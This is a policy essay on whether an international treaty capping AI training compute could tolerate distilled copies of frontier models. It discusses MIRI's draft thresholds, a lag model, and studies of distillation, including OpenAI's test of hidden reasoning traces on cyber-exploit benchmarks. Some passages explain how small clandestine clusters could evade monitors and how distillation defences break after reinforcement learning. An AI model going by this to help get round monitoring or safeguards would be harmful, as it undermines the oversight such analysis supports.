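# Can a treaty that caps AI training compute tolerate the spread of distilled capabilities that trail the frontier?

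## What would a compute-cap treaty forbid, and what does distillation do?

A compute cap limits the total computation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some researchers want governments to write such a cap into an international treaty. They reason that the most capable models come from enormous training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips, and that inspectors can find and count chips far more easily than they can police software. They hope to get a frontier halt, an agreement under which nobody trains models more capable than those that already exist.

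Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It complicates the plan because it lets a small group use a fraction of the computation to copy much of what the stronger model can do. The kind of halt that proponents describe would leave strong models already in service running, so anyone who could query them could keep making copies, possibly on too little hardware to attract inspectors.

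### Training, weights and FLOP

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the largest models probably have trillions. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights in a fixed sequence of steps to get a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Running a finished model this way is called inference.

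Training comes earlier and sets the weights. The computer runs the unfinished model on a piece of text, compares the prediction with the token that really came next, and shifts every weight a little in whichever direction would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this for trillions of tokens. They count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A rule of thumb for language models puts the total at roughly

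FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

so a model with 100 billion weights and 1.7 trillion tokens of training text takes about 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by twenty-four zeros. (Some designs use only part of their weights for each token, and then only that part counts.)

The first and usually largest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from very large datasets, mostly text from the internet and books. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any passage, but it makes a poor assistant. Post-training covers everything after that. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. The company then either keeps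 the model's parameters, or weights, on its own servers and sells access to the answers, or publishes them as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and train further.

### A small example of distillation

Suppose a company sells access to a model that solves difficult mathematics problems, and a small group elsewhere has only a mediocre open-weight model. The group sends 10,000 problems to the company's model and saves the final answers and, where the company shows them, the reasoning traces, which are the intermediate steps the model writes before answering. The group then runs ordinary post-training on its own model with these problems and solutions. The weights shift until the group's model, given a new problem of the same sort, produces working that resembles the strong model's. The strong model is called the teacher, and the group's model is called the student. The group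 never needs the teacher's weights, code or original training data.

An older form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Each example then carries more information, but this form requires closer access to the teacher than most companies sell.

Distillation takes much less compute than building the teacher, partly because somebody else has already pre-trained the student's base model. The rest of the saving comes from skipping the search. If the teacher learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, it may have made hundreds of attempts at each problem, most of them useless, and the compute went into finding out which ones worked. The student trains only on the resulting solutions.

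If each of the 10,000 solutions runs to 1,000 tokens, the student trains on 10 million tokens. By the rule of thumb above, a student with 100 billion weights uses about 6 × 10^18 FLOP in one pass through them, some 170,000 times less than the 10^24 FLOP of the pre-training example. These figures are invented, and real distillation runs are often much larger, though still small next to the pre-training of a frontier model. The saving also depends on somebody having already built a teacher that can solve the problems.

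### The draft agreement of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit whose researchers have long argued that AI far beyond human ability would probably wipe out humanity. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a complete draft of a compute-cap treaty, with commentary, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines artificial superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce one, the treaty is meant to halt progress well before that point, for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body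 under the council would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the treaty's numerical limits. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits but a council of fifteen states.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
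| Post-training, including all further training of models older than the agreement | above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Training runs under those prohibitions | above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training runs | below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Sets of AI chips | above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and a place in a monitored facility |
| Running existing models | none | Permission to continue |

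Scher and colleagues deliberately set the 10^24 FLOP line below the then-current frontier. Training DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas computation is fairly easy to define and measure. A low line also leaves a margin for algorithmic progress, which over time reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. With a numerical limit, the parties don't have to argue over what a word like "dangerous"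 means. The researchers describe their own numbers as best guesses that need more study.

A developer planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP but below the prohibited levels would have to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation before starting. American and Chinese inspectors on site would each have to approve the run. It could use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

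The rule on chips exists to make the rules on training enforceable. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a set of that size to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Any larger set, whether in one building or connected by fast network links, would have to be in a facility that its government has declared. There, monitors would use inspections, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared workloads to help check that the chips were not being used for prohibited training.

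For clusters below the sixteen-H100 limit, the treaty relies on training being slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. By the same arithmetic, they would reach the 10^23 limit on post-training in some ten weeks. Slowness is therefore a much weaker barrier to illegal post-training on a small unregistered cluster than to illegal pre-training. The drafters concede that they may have to lower the limit, perhaps to eight chips, but enforcement gets harder as the number falls. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, those with 1,000 are doubtful, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips matter a great deal for distillation. In what follows, a clandestine cluster is a set of AI chips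 used for training that somebody hides from the monitors or keeps too small for them to cover.

A compute cap does not freeze capability by itself. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper on how such agreements might end, Finke (2026) assumes a cap like MIRI's and points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. Scher and colleagues agree, so they would also ban research that makes training more efficient.

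The draft's definition of a training run includes any process that adjusts a model's weights by a learning method, such as fine-tuning, so it covers distillation. A group that starts from an open-weight base model older than the agreement would be doing post-training, and would face a limit of 10^23 FLOP and a duty to report above 10^22. But training a student model can take far less than 10^22 FLOP, in which case the group would not have to report it.

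Existing models, which could serve as teachers for distillation, would remain available. Scher and colleagues see legitimate reasons to keep running services such as the current versions of ChatGPT, and they count supervised access to AI as a reason for states to join. They also doubt that a ban on use could work. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and many of those had their weights on the open internet, where a treaty could not remove them. On their account, a treaty can still prevent large modifications. Many of the models in lawful use after the halt would have taken more computation to train than anyone could lawfully spend on a new general-purpose model. For a small actor who wanted something close to them, distillation would be the obvious route.

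Scher and colleagues' draft lets old models keep running because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem to them able to advance the creation of superintelligence much just by running. They add that once somebody has trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well, which would take more invasive measures than the draft contains.

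### The earlier draft of 2023

Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti 2023; Finke also credits Wasil as a co-author) had set its main limit at the same 10^24 FLOP but treated existing models quite differently. Above this "Moratorium Threshold", states would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems, including military ones. Between it and a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show their governments that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and information security.

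Read literally, the ban on possession and use in Miotti's 2023 draft would have obliged states to switch off every model above the compute threshold, including GPT-4, and so would have removed the best lawful teachers. Miotti also wanted states to rehearse emergency plans, such as cutting off online access to a dangerous model. Most distillers reach closed teachers through such access. Downloaded weights would remain on people's disks, illegal but usable. The 2023 draft therefore restricts distillation much more, but it would also take away tools that a very large number of people already use. Scher and colleagues call their own draft more permissive and defend it as an attempt to keep the benefits of existing models. Their draft also goes into far more detail on chips, while Miotti's asks states to report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware without saying how large.

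### No such treaty is in force

Neither text has legal standing. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they propose building towards it in stages, starting with transparency measures, then advance notice of large training runs, and finally limits that both sides can verify. MIRI adds that political will for many policies is lacking "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a near miss could change minds quickly.

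Governments have agreed to much less so far. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats both as confidence-building measures and notes that neither includes enforcement or verification. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two countries also agreed that autumn that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included this. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which American officials now use as a name for AI in general; the treaty drafts use the term much more narrowly.) At the same time, President Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which would include a compute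 cap.

### Two purposes

If the politics changed and a cap came into force, whether distilled copies would undermine it would depend on what the parties wanted from it. Finke notes that they would have to agree on why they are limiting AI as well as on the limit, and lists possible reasons, including human extinction caused by autonomous AI, engineered pandemics, and unemployment. For distillation, two purposes need separate treatment.

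One aim is to prevent superintelligence, which is the main motive of the MIRI draft. The danger grows when somebody trains a model beyond the halt-date frontier, which is the best capability of any model that exists when the halt takes effect, and it grows again when somebody trains a better one. Copies that fall short of that frontier bring superintelligence no nearer, however many there are, unless they help people do the research that the treaty forbids.

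The other is preventing misuse, such as using AI to build biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks. This depends on what existing models can already do and how many people can use those abilities without the companies' safeguards. A student that trails its teacher may still be good enough for a terrorist. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI as a tool but could not recover from losing control to a superintelligence. They also say in passing that a halt would be effective against misuse. That is plausible for the stronger models that a halt would keep anyone from building, but much less clear for models already in service, because the draft lets them run and small groups can copy them cheaply.

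Teacher models can still be queried, and student models are cheap to train. Under these conditions, can a cap on training compute still prevent superintelligence, and does it help keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them?

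## Why would a halt at the frontier also limit secretly trained copies?

Supporters of a halt argue that it would also limit distilled copies, because a student model learns from its teacher and eventually has nothing left to learn if nobody builds a better teacher. A hidden group could keep copying for twenty years and still have nothing better than the models that existed when the halt began. On this view, a treaty can tolerate some secret copying, and inspectors can focus on the large clusters where somebody might build a better model.

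The argument needs four premises.

| | Premise | Kind of claim | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distillation does not make a student more capable than its teacher. | Empirical | How close do distilled models come to the models they copy? |
| 2 | After the halt, nobody makes a teacher more capable than the halt-date frontier. | Empirical, and dependent on enforcement | Could capability outside monitored clusters keep rising after a halt? |
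| 3 | A group with a small or hidden cluster cannot get past that frontier through its own training and research. | Empirical | Could capability outside monitored clusters keep rising after a halt? |
| 4 | The world can live with many copies at the halt-date frontier. | Partly empirical, partly a judgement about risk | Are the capabilities that exist before a halt already enough for serious harm? |

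Premises 1 to 3 imply a limit on the capabilities of secretly trained copies, and premise 4 implies that this limit is good enough. The more copying there is, the more a treaty depends on these premises. The amount of copying depends on whether the cap catches distillation runs, whether companies can deny outsiders access to their models' outputs, and whether they can prevent theft of the weights.

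Premise 3 has to hold even for a group that already has a good copy of a frontier model. A group with sixteen chips probably could not build a frontier model from nothing, but it would start from an open-weight model or from a copy already close to the frontier, and a small further gain would take it past. It could also use the copy to help with the research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives some reason to doubt the premise, since it finds that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

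Premise 2, on the other hand, could be slightly wrong without disaster if the aim is only to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* separates that aim from freezing AI at its current level, which might appeal to somebody who worries about jobs, since even slightly better models could eliminate many of them. MIRI hopes that the unacceptable level of capability lies above the best existing model but does not know how far above. That uncertainty is another reason for its low cap, which it calls a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the agreement.

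In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the 2025 MIRI draft, names two conditions that any limit on training has to meet. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and whatever people can train below the limit must stay harmless. Distillation makes these conditions harder to meet, because a model trained on a small cluster can acquire abilities that took a large one to create. The small models then stay harmless only if the large models they were distilled from were harmless.

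### Arguments about slowing one country

The published arguments closest to the tolerance argument concern a slowdown in the United States alone. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. A week later, AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes domestic rules. One benefit it lists is that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil, and worse American algorithms and weights to steal. The group adds that when defences against theft and distillation are weak, it may be good to spend more time at lower levels of capability, because rivals can then take less.

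*America First*, an undated newsletter written in response to the same letter, takes the idea further. Many people believe that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down, and many, sometimes the same people, believe that Chinese models advance by copying American ones. The second belief weakens the first, because if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American companies might slow everyone, even without a treaty. The newsletter presents this as speculation with little evidence, and calls for measurements of how much each foreign release depends on American models.

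*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) rejects the claim that Chinese progress depends on distillation. It grants that outputs from frontier models give a student model's reasoning a cheap and very good start, especially early in training. But it argues that distillation is far from the main source of Chinese progress, which would not stop or slow substantially if American companies cut off access.

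That objection is serious for a plan that binds only American companies, because a Chinese company with thousands of chips and its own ideas could carry on. It matters less for a treaty, which would cap the Chinese company's training too. The remaining question under a treaty is whether groups too small or too well hidden for monitors to find could make progress without a stronger model to distill from.

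Some support for the ceiling comes from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It considers how a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute might compete by inventing better methods faster than they do, reproducing their methods, or training on their models' output. Only inventing better methods could put it in the lead, and the other two mainly help it catch up. But Epoch AI notes that a laboratory that has caught up is better placed to overtake later. Premise 3 has the same difficulty with groups that start from a good copy.

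### A model of the lag

A little notation shows what a halt does to copies over time. Let F(t) be the capability of the best model in existence at time t, and S(t) the capability of the best trailing copy. As long as companies are racing, the copy matches what the frontier was some time earlier:

S(t) ≈ F(t − L)

Here L is the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and in a trailing model. Treating L as constant is a reasonable first approximation, since Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant interval.

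Now suppose that a halt begins at time H. From then on F stays at F(H). The copies keep working through whatever the frontier achieved in its last L months, and after that they have nothing left to copy:

S(t) ≈ F(t − L) until t = H + L, and S(t) ≈ F(H) from then on.

Suppose copies trail the frontier by four months, and the frontier gains one point a month on an invented scale and stands at 100 when the halt begins.

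| Months after H | Frontier, race continues | Best copy, race continues | Frontier, halt | Best copy, halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 96 |
| 2 | 102 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| 4 | 104 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 112 | 108 | 100 | 100 |
| 24 | 124 | 120 | 100 | 100 |

For the first four months, the copies improve as fast as they would have in the race, because they are still catching up with models that companies built before the halt. The benefit starts in the fifth month and grows from there. After a year the best copy stands at 100 instead of 108, and after two years at 100 instead of 120. After T months, the halt has held the copies back by T − L months of progress, where L is their lag behind the frontier, here four months.

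Meanwhile, the leaders lose their advantage. The copies begin four points behind and end up level. Each capability still takes four months to reach the copies, so L as defined does not change, but the gap between the best model and the best copy, in months of progress, shrinks from four to zero. In this example, the halt does impose a ceiling, but a government that wants its own AI to stay better than anything a hidden group can train keeps that lead for only four months.

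The model reduces many abilities to one number, but a student can learn mathematics from one teacher and programming from another. Such a student might beat each of its teachers overall without exceeding the best of them in any single subject, so the ceiling makes sense only if F(H) means the best existing performance in each subject. The frontier also includes models that no outsider can query. Epoch AI points out that companies might keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to chosen customers. Copies would then approach only the best teacher that distillers could reach, unless somebody stole the stronger model's weights.

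The lag after a halt could differ from the lag in a race. It might be shorter, because everyone copying would target the same few unchanging models. Or it might be much longer, because the companies that have kept close behind the frontier used far more hardware than a hidden group would have. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what the MIRI draft would permit.

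### Copying on sixteen chips

A hidden group with sixteen H100s would take about ten weeks to reach the draft's limit on post-training, while a company with 2,000 H100s would take about fourteen hours. Training a model also usually takes more than one attempt. AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, and Epoch AI finds that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that trail the frontier, use much more on experiments than on their final training runs. If producing a good student model took twenty runs of this size (an invented number), the company would finish in twelve days and the hidden group in about four years. With runs a tenth as large, the group would still need about five months.

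Secretly trained copies would also be limited by their size. Epoch AI finds that abilities get harder to transfer as the student shrinks, and its analyst would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. A group could avoid a small student by starting from one of the largest open-weight models, but the weights of the best of these take up about 1 terabyte, by Barnett's figure, and sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. Ordinary training has to store several more numbers for each weight, so such a model would not fit. Methods that train only a small add-on to the weights would fit much more easily, though they change less of the model. Copying may also not be enough by itself, because reasoning well across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute on any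 hardware.

In the notation above, a small group has a longer lag and its own ceiling, K, which depends on the best student its hardware can train. Its copies approach the lower of F(H) and K.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, distillation makes unusually efficient use of a small compute budget. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that a strong teacher can raise the capability a student gains from each additional FLOP, and that existing ways of counting compute miss this. Second, a halt gives slow groups time to catch up. In a race, a group that needs three years to copy a model always has a copy of a three-year-old model. Under a halt, the same group has a copy of the best accessible model after three years and keeps it for as long as the halt lasts, which could be decades in MIRI's plan. The extra time makes up for slow copying,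 but it does much less about K, unless methods for training small models improve in the meantime.

### Does it matter if everyone reaches the ceiling?

*AI breakout time*, a forum post of September 2026, objects to setting a ceiling at a level that merely looks safe. It considers several ways to pause AI, including freezing development at the existing frontier and letting laggards catch up with the leader but go no further, which is roughly where the lag model ends up. The problem is that AI models help to build their successors, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous model should take less time than going from 60% to 80%. A model that is harmless in itself might still bring its owner so close to a dangerous one that inspectors would have no time to react.

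The post models its remedy on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Governments would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to build something gravely dangerous, such as an AI that improves itself without human help or one that enables attacks with biological weapons. Because such estimates are very uncertain, the two-to-three-year target is meant to leave at least one year in practice. If the existing frontier is already too close to that danger, companies would destroy the weights of their strongest models. The post gives its author's instinct, as of September 2026, that this applied at least to OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's best models.

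There is no good defense of tolerating the copies if they reach people with plenty of chips. When a halt begins, a trailing group has further to go than the leader, but it loses that extra distance once it catches up. This objection is weaker for a group with sixteen chips, by the post's own reasoning. Chips and starting level are partly interchangeable there, so a pause that permits a stronger model but only half as many chips might leave the same breakout time. Someone with a frontier-level copy and very little hardware might therefore still be years from anything worse. How many years depends on how much the copy speeds up research and how far that research can go without large experiments.

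### Governing a moving frontier instead

Other researchers want to govern AI through chips without any fixed ceiling. Aarne and Petrie (2025) assume that the frontier will keep moving in *Part III* of a report series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A flexHEG is a proposed security processor, installed alongside an AI chip, that could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed or block forbidden uses. Critics of such schemes object that algorithmic progress gradually loosens any limit on compute.

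Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements usually make large training runs more productive too. Whoever has the most compute therefore stays ahead, even as weaker actors gain abilities that only the leaders used to have, and the leaders can use their better models to build countermeasures. So governing the "ever-moving frontier" will probably be enough, without defending a fixed limit on capabilities forever. They would probably even exempt consumer graphics chips. People could use small numbers of these for fine-tuning, but they think malicious users would be unlikely to get a powerful model's weights. Distillation weakens that reason, since a student model needs only the powerful model's outputs, not its weights.

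Much of the reasoning goes back to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They treat a model's performance p as a function of the money i that somebody invests in training compute:

p = f(i)

The function f improves over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, and this has two effects. The access effect lets people reach a given performance for less money. For instance, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets people who spend the same money reach a higher performance. For example, a large company might be the first to train a model with some new capability X. A medium-sized company can afford to do it later, and an individual later still, but by then the large company's models are far better. The leaders have also increased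 their spending much faster than anyone else, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, which widens the gap further.

A halt removes the performance effect at the frontier but not the access effect. Pilz and colleagues find that when a task has no room left for improvement, smaller actors gradually catch up with the leaders. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further investment hardly helped. A treaty would impose its ceiling by law, but smaller actors would still catch up, which agrees with the last rows of the table above.

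The access effect would get weaker under a treaty like MIRI's, which also bans research into more efficient training. Cheaper hardware is harder to rule out. AI chips have roughly doubled their performance per dollar every two years, so if that continued, chips equivalent to sixteen H100s would cost a quarter as much after four years. Because the limit is on computing capacity, lower prices would not let any single hidden cluster lawfully grow, but more groups could afford one unless the treaty's controls on chip production kept prices up.

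A halt removes the moving-frontier argument's central assumption, that defenders can count on having a better model than attackers. Once the lag has run out, a hidden group with enough hardware might have a model about as capable as the best that any government has. Supporters of a halt accept this because the alternative is to keep building stronger models, which Scher and colleagues think ends in superintelligence.

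Leaders keep their chips during a halt, and the strictest option in AI Futures Project's proposals would have companies devote all of them to serving customers with existing models. Barnett notes that a frontier model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so a hidden group could use a good copy but could not run many. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 6,250 times the capacity of a cluster with sixteen, and its operators could use that capacity to run more instances of a model or to let each instance reason for longer, which often improves the answers. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders near a performance ceiling to be able to defend themselves in this way.

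How much that helps depends on the threat. Finding and fixing software flaws is largely a matter of searching, and thousands of model instances can search a great deal of code. Because a halt keeps attackers' models at a fixed level, defenders also have time to finish. Defence may be much harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. They add that the balance between attack and defence could become decisive when nobody has a better model than anyone else. Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on defence at all. They think it overwhelmingly likely that advancing AI would produce at least one technology too dangerous to defend against, and they give biological weapons as a possible example.

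## How close do distilled models come to the models they copy?

In the lag model, every student eventually matches its teacher. Real students often fall short, though further training sometimes takes them beyond what they could learn from the teacher's outputs. A treaty can more easily tolerate students that stop well below the halt-date frontier, but students that keep improving after the copying ends cast doubt on premises 1 and 3.

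### OpenAI's experiment with hidden reasoning

The most direct evidence on a dangerous skill comes from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). "Adversarial distillation" is the company's term for copying a model's abilities without permission. OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, and it wanted to know how much hiding the full traces achieves.

OpenAI had a teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship that autumn, work through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It then trained two students that started from the same pre-trained model. One learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces, and the other from what an ordinary user sees, with summaries in place of the reasoning. Both then went through a light round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them before and after it on ExploitBench, which measures how far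 a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browsers, and SEC-bench Pro, another test of cyber skills.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), gives the scores at the study's largest inference budget, which let a model write up to about 520,000 tokens while working on a problem.

| Test | Training so far | Student taught with summaries | Student taught with exact traces |
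|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Distillation only | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Distillation only | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Immediately after distillation, the student trained on summaries could hardly do SEC-bench Pro at all, while the student trained on exact traces scored nine times as high. Reinforcement learning then closed much of that gap, raising the weaker student to four-fifths of the stronger one's score. On ExploitBench, the weaker student finished with a little under three-quarters of the stronger one's score.

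The order changed at smaller budgets. With about 16,000 tokens, the student taught with summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, and the student taught with exact traces scored 13.6%. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish report on the study, adds that after reinforcement learning the student taught with exact traces led only at the largest budget. One possible reason is that a model trained on long reasoning writes at length and runs out of tokens, while a model trained on summaries answers sooner.

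*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, students taught with easily obtained outputs improve as much as students taught with full hidden traces. OpenAI's results agree at small thinking budgets but disagree at the largest, which probably matters most for a hidden group because it can let its model think for as long as it likes.

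OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces limits the transfer of cyber abilities, and it plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it also published the results that weaken it. The study compares the two students with each other, so it does not measure how far either fell below the teacher.

Two results matter for a treaty, and both hold for either student. First, the traces recorded only programming and defensive work, yet training on them raised scores on a test of attacking software. OpenAI infers that records of permitted work can teach skills beyond that work. Second, reinforcement learning nearly doubled both students' ExploitBench scores without any new material from the teacher. The earlier distillation may have made this training more effective, but a student can clearly keep improving after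 it stops copying.

### What students keep and what they lose

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether student models acquire real ability or only imitate their teachers' style. The students of that year learned mostly from ChatGPT's final answers, and some looked almost as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that human raters liked these models because they had picked up ChatGPT's confident style. On tasks that their training examples did not cover, the students had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. The paper recommended building better base models over collecting more imitation data. Microsoft researchers responded the same year with Orca, a student trained on step-by-step explanations, which did much better on reasoning tests.

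Training on reasoning traces has since settled most of that dispute in the students' favour. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 to write about 800,000 worked solutions, including false starts and self-corrections. It kept the correct and readable ones and trained six open-weight models on them with ordinary supervised learning and no reinforcement learning. These students had between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, compared with R1's 671 billion. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 gives their scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong secondary-school pupils; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

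| Model | Weights (billions) | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student from Llama | 70 | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Student from Qwen | 32 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student from Qwen | 14 | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student from Llama | 8 | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Student from Qwen | 7 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student from Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

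The Qwen student with 32 billion weights has about a twentieth as many weights as its teacher, R1, and scores around nine-tenths as high. The smallest student scores about a third as high as R1 in mathematics and a quarter as high in programming, and it does only somewhat better than guessing on the science questions. The choice of base model also matters, since the Llama student with 70 billion weights is more than twice the size of the best Qwen student and scores no higher in mathematics. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning without a teacher. That model scored 47% on the mathematics contest, compared with 72.6% for the Qwen student of the same size that was trained on R1's solutions.

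Stronger base models also learn more from the same training data. In experiments that trained models on solutions to a toy arithmetic game, stronger models learned habits, such as going back to correct a mistake, that helped them with other kinds of problem, while weaker models mostly learned to write longer answers. Students also copy their teacher's habits. R1 tends to switch approaches before following any of them far, and students trained on its solutions do the same. Removing the most erratic solutions from the training set produces better students, and low-quality solutions reduce performance broadly.

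Some apparent failures come from stopping training too early. A distilled model's performance on subjects outside its training data can fall at first and then recover with more training, so a short experiment can make the model look worse than a longer one would.

The teacher may matter little in a narrow field. Lu (2025) observes in *On-Policy Distillation* that smaller models with stronger training often beat larger general-purpose models in the field they trained for. Researchers at CTGT, a company that sells AI to financial firms, report in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) that their version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 83.6% on a financial reasoning test. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, scored 81.9% with the same token budget and cost 160 times as much per query. The researchers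 also found that a model trained on its own outputs did as well as one taught by a more advanced Chinese model. CTGT has products to sell and chose the test, so the exact margin deserves little weight. But if a model can improve this much without a better teacher, premise 1 cannot hold separately for every skill.

Distillation copies a model's individual skills more easily than its full range of capabilities. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on distillation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries the findings, reports that the method can preserve selected skills in smaller systems but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The projects in those documents were often narrow. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele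 AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes one from 2024, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights.

Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks, and most of the tests above consist of short problems. As an invented example, suppose that a teacher gets each step of a task right 99.9% of the time, a student does so 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole task. On a ten-step task, the teacher succeeds 99% of the time and the student 90%, so the two seem close. On a hundred-step task, the teacher still succeeds 90% of the time, but the student succeeds only 37% of the time. A model that notices and fixes its mistakes loses much less, so learning to backtrack helps more on long tasks than on short exams. Still, a student's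 exam scores are a poor guide to whether it could run a long research project or a cyberattack with many stages.

### How far open-weight models trail

Most estimates of the capability lag come from open-weight models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data up to about October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or around 7 points on the index. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months and 8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart.

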